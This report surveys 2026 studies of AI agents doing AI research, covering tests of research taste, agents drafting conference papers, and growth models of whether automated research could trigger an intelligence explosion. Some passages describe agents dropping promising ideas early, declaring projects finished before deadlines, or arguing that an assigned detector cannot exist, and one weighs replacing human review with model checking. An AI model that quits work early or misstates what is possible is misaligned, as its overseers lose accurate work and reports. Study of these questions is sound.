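Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found none with an invented component, meaning one that did not exist in the literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published parts. The human experts didn't invent anything either, and their submissions were 20 per cent tuned, 72 per cent combined and 8 per cent modified. Forty hours on one chip is probably the wrong setting to look for originality in people or models.

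In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring formula and the data for checking progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. No expert attempted the harder version, so human performance might have fallen as much. Still, the drops are consistent with models relying heavily on a clear score, which much of frontier research lacks.

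Anthropic looked at similar choices in its researchers' own work. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn and later corrected it. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

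As Anthropic acknowledges, this comparison is unfair to the researchers because it includes only moments when they had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In the cases where the researcher chose badly, the model will still have chosen well 80 per cent of the time, so it will seem far better even though the two are equally good. A score of 64 per cent is therefore no evidence that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's staff. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative because both models faced the same moments, although with 129 cases it is only about twice the standard error.

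### Judging proposals

Researchers also have to decide which projects to start. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least 2 points apart.

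Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

The way a choice is presented can affect models' judgments. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a set of 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering decisions, therefore asks every question in both orders and gives credit only if the model is right both times. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected.

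The human score of 77 per cent needs as much scrutiny as the models' scores, because it covers only the cases left after Baig and colleagues removed the less clear ones. Before any discussion, and with unsure judgements included, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a low score could mean that a model's judgement is bad or just that it differs from the experts'. Still, a model that can't identify the proposals experts feel sure about is not ready to choose projects for them.

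### Open questions

The hardest test so far gave agents a research question and asked for a publishable paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model usually receives. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not look them up, and the researchers who wrote the papers knew the questions well enough to grade the results in detail.

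The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credits for chips. They handled all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the ones the researchers had started with.

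The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had tested their good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other considered and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it stopped looking for approaches and argued in its paper that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the argument "a huge leap".

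The agents could find out that their papers were weak. Each had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the criticisms the authors later made. But it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded to both by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They reported their negative results honestly.

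Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases probably don't explain the result, since the agents' own reviewer had no stake in it and also rejected the drafts. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software failed in much the same way, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

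The study also had no human control, such as a good researcher given six days and the same question. It therefore shows that agents fall short of a conference paper, but not whether they fall short of a person with equal time.

### Why the results differ

A reader who saw only the first few tests would conclude that agents had overtaken human researchers, and one who saw only the last would think they had barely started. Differences between models can't explain this, because Claude Opus 4.8 took part in four of the tests:

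| Test | What people had already decided | Result for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten alignment failures | The problem and the benchmarks | Its best methods beat those of 28 researchers |
| TasteVal | The problem and the scoring formula | 0.84 times the compute efficiency of the best expert |
| TASTE | The two proposals to compare | No better than chance |
| Unpublished papers | The research question | Both papers rejected |

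Whether an agent has a reliable score to work towards seems to matter most. With a score, it can try many things, keep what helps and recover from bad choices, so it needs little judgement about any single step. The agents writing papers had plenty of feedback, but it came as prose, and they had to decide for themselves which criticisms meant starting again.

This also suggests that research taste is several skills, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment, knowing whether to believe the result and recognising a dead end, and that a model can be good at one and poor at another. Two further studies support this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by agents with the papers that researchers went on to publish in the same areas. The agents fell well short of the researchers, mainly because they couldn't turn the field's directions into the concrete approaches people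 used, and less because they missed those directions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found nearly the reverse in political economy. The newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The two studies cover different fields and set different standards. Predicting which topics will be popular is much easier than finding a better question than an expert did. A strong study design may also differ greatly from the one researchers chose, and *IdeaTaste* would then count it as a miss. Models could therefore have good taste in research directions but poor taste in questions.

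### Will research taste improve as other skills did?

Anthropic thinks models might acquire research taste, just as they became good at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles after once failing at both. The multipliers in TasteVal and the 129 next steps both show improvement. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, so extra reasoning can improve at least one model's judgement.

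Progress may be slower because reinforcement learning depends on a grader, and research taste is hard to grade. A company can choose between two experiments by running both and comparing the scores within days. Choosing between two research programmes is harder to grade because the answer may take years, and usually nobody finds out what the rejected programme would have achieved. A company could train on experts' preferences instead, but if experts agree only 53 per cent of the time, most of what the model learns from will be noise.

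AI reviewers might offer a way round this. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if a model can recognise poor research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, the reviewer's verdict could serve as the reward. Their experiment can't show whether this would work, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times.

Predicting how an experiment will turn out is a useful part of research taste, because a researcher who can do it doesn't need to run the experiment. This skill is easy to test, and models are improving at it steadily but not very fast. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models' accuracy is now about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will cover 90 per cent of that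 distance around October 2030.

Judgement about experiments with quick, clear results will probably keep improving, because companies can train for it directly. No comparable trend exists yet for choosing problems. The newest models don't appear to have closed the wider gap either. When Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

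AI companies may also need less taste than this discussion assumes. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that, and a few people with good judgement could direct many of them. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on the kind of open-ended research their agents failed at.

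## Would automated research make progress accelerate?

A few people directing many capable agents could get much more research done than they do today. But progress would keep speeding up only if each improvement added enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Economists modeled this problem decades before AI could do research, and most estimates of whether AI progress will accelerate build on their model.

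### When ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Rich countries had employed more and more researchers for decades, yet their economies weren't growing any faster. Jones's explanation was that each advance makes the next one harder to find. Applied to AI, his formula is

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. λ describes how much faster the work goes when more effort is applied at once. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

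If λ and β are both 1, a company that has doubled its efficiency needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If its effort stays the same, the next doubling takes twice as long as the last one.

The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. When growth is steady, it is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated it for several fields. In the US economy, research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while productivity grew by 1.41 per cent, which gives a return of about 0.27. Software did much better:

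| Field | Return to research | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (attempts needed) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are wide because Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run growth figure for each field. They measured effort by counting paper authors, which leaves out computing power, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program with public records of how many tests its developers run each day. Its estimated return was about 0.82, but the true value could be 1.

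More data does not always help. US research effort and productivity rose together so smoothly for 66 years that Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that the measured effort had no effect.

### Adding AI to the model

In Jones's model, better technology doesn't create more researchers. AI changes this, because better methods produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more research. Suppose each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds s per cent to research effort. R then grows in proportion to A^s, and the formula becomes

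growth rate of A = θ × A^(λs − β)

As efficiency rises, growth slows if λs is smaller than β, stays steady if they are equal, and accelerates if λs is larger. Growth therefore accelerates only if the strength of the loop, defined as the return to research multiplied by s, exceeds 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year, β is 1, and people and chips stay fixed.

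| Strength of the loop | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 0.5 (slowing) | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 1 (steady) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 (accelerating) | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

A loop too weak to make progress accelerate can still make it much faster. With a strength of 0.5, five doublings take about 11 years instead of 31. With a strength of 1.5, the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense. Nothing real grows to infinity, however, and the last row applies only while the loop keeps its strength. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect that to last forever.

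To make the condition measurable, they split s into two parts. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. The condition multiplies these elasticities, so a loop with two strong links can still be weak overall. For instance, if more capable models added nothing to research effort, the loop would not speed up progress, even if better methods greatly improved the models.

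### Fast progress and accelerating progress

METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. This does not show that the loop has passed the threshold of 1, because Anthropic has also been adding chips and staff, which can speed up progress even when the loop is well below it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar threshold using a different model. It defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, a small gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the effect of the gain fades. In the simplest version of the model, buying more chips or hiring more researchers speeds up a company's progress but doesn't change its reproduction number.

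A company that has only just passed 1 may also look much like one that is merely growing quickly, since the extra gains are small at first. Burtsev therefore thinks a steep line on a benchmark chart is poor evidence either way. Researchers would have to measure how much a better model helps with the work on its successor, and compare that with how much harder the work has become.

The length of a development cycle also limits the acceleration. A new method can't help with research until the company has trained, tested and deployed a model that uses it. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, a gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 every six months, however much research the company does in between.

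Companies also learn from one another. Suppose an advance at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further advances at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements from a single company may therefore not show an acceleration across the field.

### How strong is the loop now?

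Cunningham and colleagues used public figures to make a rough estimate. For the return to research, they divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They took Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency triples each year. They measured effort by averaging the growth of staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs research agents, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff and chips have both roughly tripled each year, and spending on agents was probably still small, so they assumed effort triples too. This gives a return of 1.

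Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used as the basis of its estimate for Anthropic. A model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles. They assumed that a gain in efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in compute. That assumption may fail if compute stops growing, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale.

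With values of 1 and 6.5, the remaining link must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index must therefore add more than about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured that directly, but recent history gives a rough comparison. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's researchers were reporting that they produced about 4 times as much with AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the fourfold increase works out to about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087), which makes the loop's strength 0.56. A strength of 1 would have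 required about a 12-fold increase.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. They describe the calculation as very rough. One problem is that the staff survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, and the two models may have different scores.

The fourfold figure also covers only people's output, while total research effort includes compute. If labour and compute contributed equally, research effort would rise with the square root of labour, so making everyone 4 times as productive would only double it. The gain per point would then be about 4 per cent.

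The 9 per cent average could also mislead in the other direction, because the latest points may be worth much more than the first ones. Suppose that AI made researchers only 1.2 times as productive after the first ten points and 4 times as productive after all sixteen. Each of the last six points would then have added about 20 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect something like this pattern. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

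They also suggest estimating the missing link from how a company spends its money. Using a 2023 study of training and running models, they calculate that a one-point rise in capability is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old model. The effect on research effort is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running agents. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running agents if the figure is 30 per cent, and all of it if the figure is 15 per cent. No company has published the share it spends on this.

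### How easily the answer changes

Two of the inputs are especially uncertain. Ho later estimated that efficiency across all of training, including reinforcement learning, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The fourfold productivity gain is the staff's own estimate, and it would fall to 2.7-fold if they overestimated as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

The following calculation uses different values in the formula and does not come from Cunningham and colleagues. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort still triples, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3), and the threshold falls from 15 per cent per point to about 7 per cent.

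| Increase in researchers' output | Gain per point | Loop strength if efficiency grows 3 times a year | Loop strength if it grows 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2.7 times | 6% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The faster estimate of efficiency growth reverses the conclusion, but only if researchers' output rises more than 3.2 times. With a smaller gain, the loop does not pass 1.

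The faster estimate does not fit the rest of the calculation very well. If 6.5 is right, a rise of 16 points means that effective compute grew about 12-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which came out more than a year apart. Efficiency growth of 10-fold a year would account for nearly all of that, so additional training compute could have contributed almost nothing. Two models from one company are weak evidence, but they make the values in the top right-hand corner of the table less likely.

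The value of 1 for the return could also be too high, because it comes from dividing one growth rate by the other, which is accurate only when growth is steady. Erdil and colleagues tried this shortcut on Stockfish, where efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and got a return of 2.4. Their more careful method gave 0.82. If the shortcut exaggerated AI's return as much, each point would have to add about 45 per cent to research effort. The shortcut came closer to their preferred estimates for the four software fields in the earlier table, but they had used it to help set their starting assumptions, so the closer match is only weak evidence that the shortcut is accurate.

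The loop strength still seems more likely than not to have been below 1 up to mid-2026. It is much harder to tell whether it has stayed below 1, because the return and the effect of each new model may both have changed since then.

### How fast and how far after full automation?

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate covers a period when people still did much of the research. If AI does all of it, the condition for acceleration becomes simpler. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that better algorithms would then let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort, so s is 1, and progress accelerates if the return to research exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of that return is exactly 1.

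Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this case in "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including architectures, training methods and data. Eth and Davidson judged from past software progress that the return could well be above 1, which would allow progress to accelerate on a fixed number of chips, so a company would not have to wait for new chip factories.

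Davidson and Thomas Houlden went on to ask how large such an acceleration might be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their answer depends on three quantities:

- how much full automation speeds up software progress at first, for which they used a range of 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8
- the return to research, for which they used 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2
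- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put at between 6 and 16 further tenfold gains in efficiency

They drew many combinations of these values and found about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' progress would happen in that time. Both figures assume that AI has already automated the research.

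The initial speed-up matters more here than one might expect. A simple calculation with the growth model shows why. The calculation, which is not Davidson and Houlden's, assumes that efficiency was tripling each year, that full automation makes research 8 times as fast, that λ is 0.6, and that the number of chips stays fixed.

| Return to research | Time for 3 years' efficiency gains | Time for 10 years' efficiency gains |
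|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (slowing) | 6 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 (steady) | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 (accelerating) | 4 months | 9 months |

The first three years' gains arrive within about six months in all three cases, including the one where progress is slowing down. The return to research makes a large difference only over longer periods. So even if progress never became self-sustaining, full automation could bring several years of change within months, as long as the initial speed-up was that large.

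The evidence for the initial speed-up is therefore particularly important, and it isn't strong. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page objected that half the inputs to the estimate of how steeply automation would raise the pace were guesses by five lab employees. The commenter also found no justification for the assumption about how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. This is a fair criticism of the 60 and 20 per cent figures. The broader point that a large one-time jump could matter as much as a self-sustaining loop doesn't depend on those guesses, but the estimated size of the jump does.

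### When AI pays for its own chips

These calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but companies buy more chips when their models earn more money. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by adding two loops, which treat chips bought with AI revenue as part of the feedback instead of as an outside input. In the first loop, revenue from better models pays for training compute and data, which improve the models further. In the second, the revenue pays for experiments and research agents, which lead to better methods. The strengths of these two loops and the original one add together, so the total can exceed 1 even if no single loop does.

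Their earlier figures show roughly how much help the original loop would need. If its strength is 0.56, the other two loops have to supply 0.44. Suppose a company spends all its extra revenue on training compute. A 1 per cent increase in compute raises capability by 6.5 per cent on their scale, so each point on the index would need to add about 7 per cent to revenue (0.44 / 6.5).

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If it grew by only the 7 per cent per point that the loop needs, their models would have to gain 16 points a year to account for all of that growth. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, so judging by them, revenue has grown a little faster per point than the loop needs. But some of that growth comes from customers who are only now discovering what existing models can do, and it would have happened without better ones. Investors also still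 fund much of the companies' spending. Their enthusiasm can let the loop run faster than revenue alone would support, but it can also vanish quickly.

Across the economy, this loop has so far been weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. The original loop can strengthen even if these figures don't improve, because it depends only on AI being good at AI research, while the economic loops depend on AI being good at things people will pay for.

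*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network of such connections. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI can help design better chips, and better chips can run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

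In one simulation, based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, so it can't be used to predict whether or when that will happen. Its more useful result is that the other sectors need little automation. Someone who believes that software alone will fall just short of the threshold should not be very reassured, because a little help from chip design and investment could make up the difference. The economic loops would take longer to have an effect, since chip factories and power stations take years to build, while a better training method can be installed in hours.

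### What a faster pace would change

Much of what people do to keep AI safe takes a fixed amount of time. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic. If research were going 8 times as fast as before, a company would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 88 weeks, and the report would describe models that far out of date. Laws, court cases and safety standards take longer still. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that sudden jumps in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place against models with harmful goals.

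A company could respond by reviewing its models as thoroughly as before, but the public would then fall further behind. Suppose it tests each model for four months before release. At the old pace, its internal models are four months ahead of the public ones. At 8 times that pace, the same delay would put them ahead by what used to be 32 months of progress, and outsiders who can test only the public models would be evaluating systems far behind the company's latest. To keep the gap at four months of progress at the old pace, the company would have to finish its tests in about two weeks.

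The gap between companies could grow in the same way. If one company automates its research six months before a rival and then moves 8 times as fast, it makes four years' progress before the rival automates its own. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that one company or government could gain access to capabilities vastly better than anyone else's, even if it started only slightly ahead. Shared methods and departing employees would narrow the lead, but they would also spread the acceleration to more companies.

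Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another while most office work changed slowly, which could make it hard for companies and governments to judge how fast AI was improving. Workers would probably also find faster change harder to adjust to, because an industry that shrinks over three years has to dismiss people, whereas over thirty years it can shrink largely as they retire.

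## What could hold the pace down?

A loop that accelerates progress can still weaken later. Research may run short of people's time, chips for experiments or easy improvements, and companies may slow down on purpose.

### Work that stays at human speed

Suppose agents do 80 per cent of the work of AI research 10 times faster than people did, and the other 20 per cent takes as long as ever. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, so research runs only 3.6 times faster. In general,

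speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the share of the work that stays at human speed and s is how many times faster the rest runs.

| Share at human speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still do 20 per cent of the work, making the agents another 10 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Cutting the human share to 5 per cent instead, without speeding up the agents, raises it from 3.6 to 6.9 times.

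People are most likely to keep the work of setting direction and reviewing output. Setting direction needn't take long, since one decision can keep many agents busy. Review is a bigger constraint because it grows with output, and it is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company could have people check only the riskiest changes, or let another model do the checking. Human review therefore limits the pace only as long as the company insists on it, but giving it up means more mistakes go uncaught.

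The effect of the remaining work also depends on the strength of bottlenecks, a term Benjamin Jones uses in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2026). The table assumes the strictest kind, in which a project needs a fixed amount of every task. But a lab may be able to make up for choosing experiments hastily by running more of them. Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this. With 20 per cent of tasks left to people and unlimited AI labour, the formula gives a maximum speed-up of 5 times under the strict assumption, but 62 times with the flexibility that Tadepalli considers most plausible.

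The human share is probably shrinking too. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work, and horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a human share of 20 per cent would fall to 8 per cent in a little over four months. But the estimate uses a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, and choosing a research direction may take a person only an afternoon yet be beyond a model that can program for a week.

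In Tadepalli's simulations, the human share shrank fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration in 85 per cent of cases. The AI labour each chip can supply grew fast enough in only 56 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs, so they are not probabilities, but they suggest that human work is less likely to prevent an acceleration than slow growth in AI labour per chip. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

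### Enough chips for experiments

A company with thousands of automated researchers may still have too few chips to test their ideas. How much that matters depends on whether labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if careful thought can replace experiments, for instance when a researcher spots a design flaw before training a model, and complements if even the best researchers must test every idea with its own run.

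Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is 0 when research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, below 1 when they are complements, and above 1 when they are substitutes. The table shows what happens if labour grows 100-fold while compute stays the same, assuming the two matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
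| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

The last value comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the elasticity from companies' past choices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can do some of the employees' work. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

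Another version of the estimate counted experiments instead of raw compute, since researchers may need tests close to the size of a frontier model. These tests have become more expensive because frontier models have grown faster than chip prices have fallen. For example, if arithmetic costs a tenth as much but a frontier run is 100 times larger, a test at that size costs 10 times as much. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if they could not do without these tests. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

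The two estimates therefore support opposite conclusions, even though they cover the same companies and years. If the first is right, automated researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of chips, whereas under the second, progress would soon stall unless better methods made new ideas easier to find.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in their data, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. The first is also uncertain, because calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, below the dividing line.

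More data of this kind would not help much, because wages, chip prices and model sizes have all changed together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using agents as the labour to save money. A lab could double the agents for some teams, the chips for others, and both for a third group. If doubling the agents alone achieved little but doubling both achieved a lot, agents and chips would be complements. Asking research managers what they would expect to happen would be cheaper but give weaker evidence.

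The answer may also change as models improve. Claude Opus 5.5 already needs less than half as much compute as the best human expert on small research tasks, so better choices can replace some experiments. It would take an experiment inside a company to find out whether that holds near the size of a frontier model.

### When the easy gains run out

Automated researchers might also use up the improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

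k × e^(−pP − aA) + (1 − k) × e^(−pP)

Here k is the share of apples within the agents' reach, P and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and a are the rates at which each picks apples. Suppose half the apples are within the agents' reach, and agents pick them 10 times as fast as people do for the same money (a = 1 and p = 0.1).

| Amount spent | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
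|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |

People outperform the agents once the budget exceeds about 7. The best plan is to spend the first 2.2 on agents and the rest on people. Running the agents a second time doesn't double the harvest, because they have already picked nearly all the fruit on the lower branches. If AI research works like this, each new model brings a one-time jump, and then progress returns to its old rate.

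However, newer models can find harder improvements, and a discovery by a person can bring more improvements within an agent's reach. Cunningham and Shetty think progress could become self-sustaining if each generation of models improved its successor by more than the generation before it did. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain, which nobody knows.

METR (2026) tested this idea by measuring agents' "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more than agents for the same money. In the example above it is about 7. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. METR used interviews and a model's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that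 contributors had put in about 1,650 hours, worth around $250,000, and that each further 1 per cent improvement cost roughly $2,500 of labour.

METR gave agents based on six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to try to beat a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, but the contest's maintainer thought only around 60 per cent of that was worth adopting. The maintainer described the agents' work in general as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but admired one change GPT-5.5 made to the program that loads the data.

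The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $3,300 to $14,400 if people need $10,000 to gain 1 per cent, and falls to $120 if they need only $1,000. METR probably set the human cost too low, because it did not count the roughly 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over a year. Those hours would add almost a third to METR's total for all contributors.

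Even so, this is good evidence that agents from the first half of 2026, working alone, soon ran out of ideas on code that people had tuned for two years. It is weaker evidence about newer models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that the study did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. By October, Jaffe and Sherburn had found four tasks on which Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the human experts for less money. Opus 5.5 had no expenditure horizon on those tasks, because human performance never caught up within the budgets they tested.

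Those were new tasks, though, and a new task has plenty of easy improvements to find. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark for making AI software run faster, tests more directly whether agents plateau. It gave GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 the same number of chip-hours either as one long run or as two or four short ones, and counted only the best of the short runs. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, so the agents were usually still making good use of the later hours. Some plateaus in other studies may have occurred because agents stopped early. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.

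### Gains in only part of the work

Agents are also likely to improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose a training method has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute, and agents can improve only the second. Doubling that step's efficiency cuts the total from 100 units to 75, which makes the whole method 33 per cent more efficient. The next three doublings add 20, 11 and 6 per cent, because the total can never fall below the 50 units that the first step uses.

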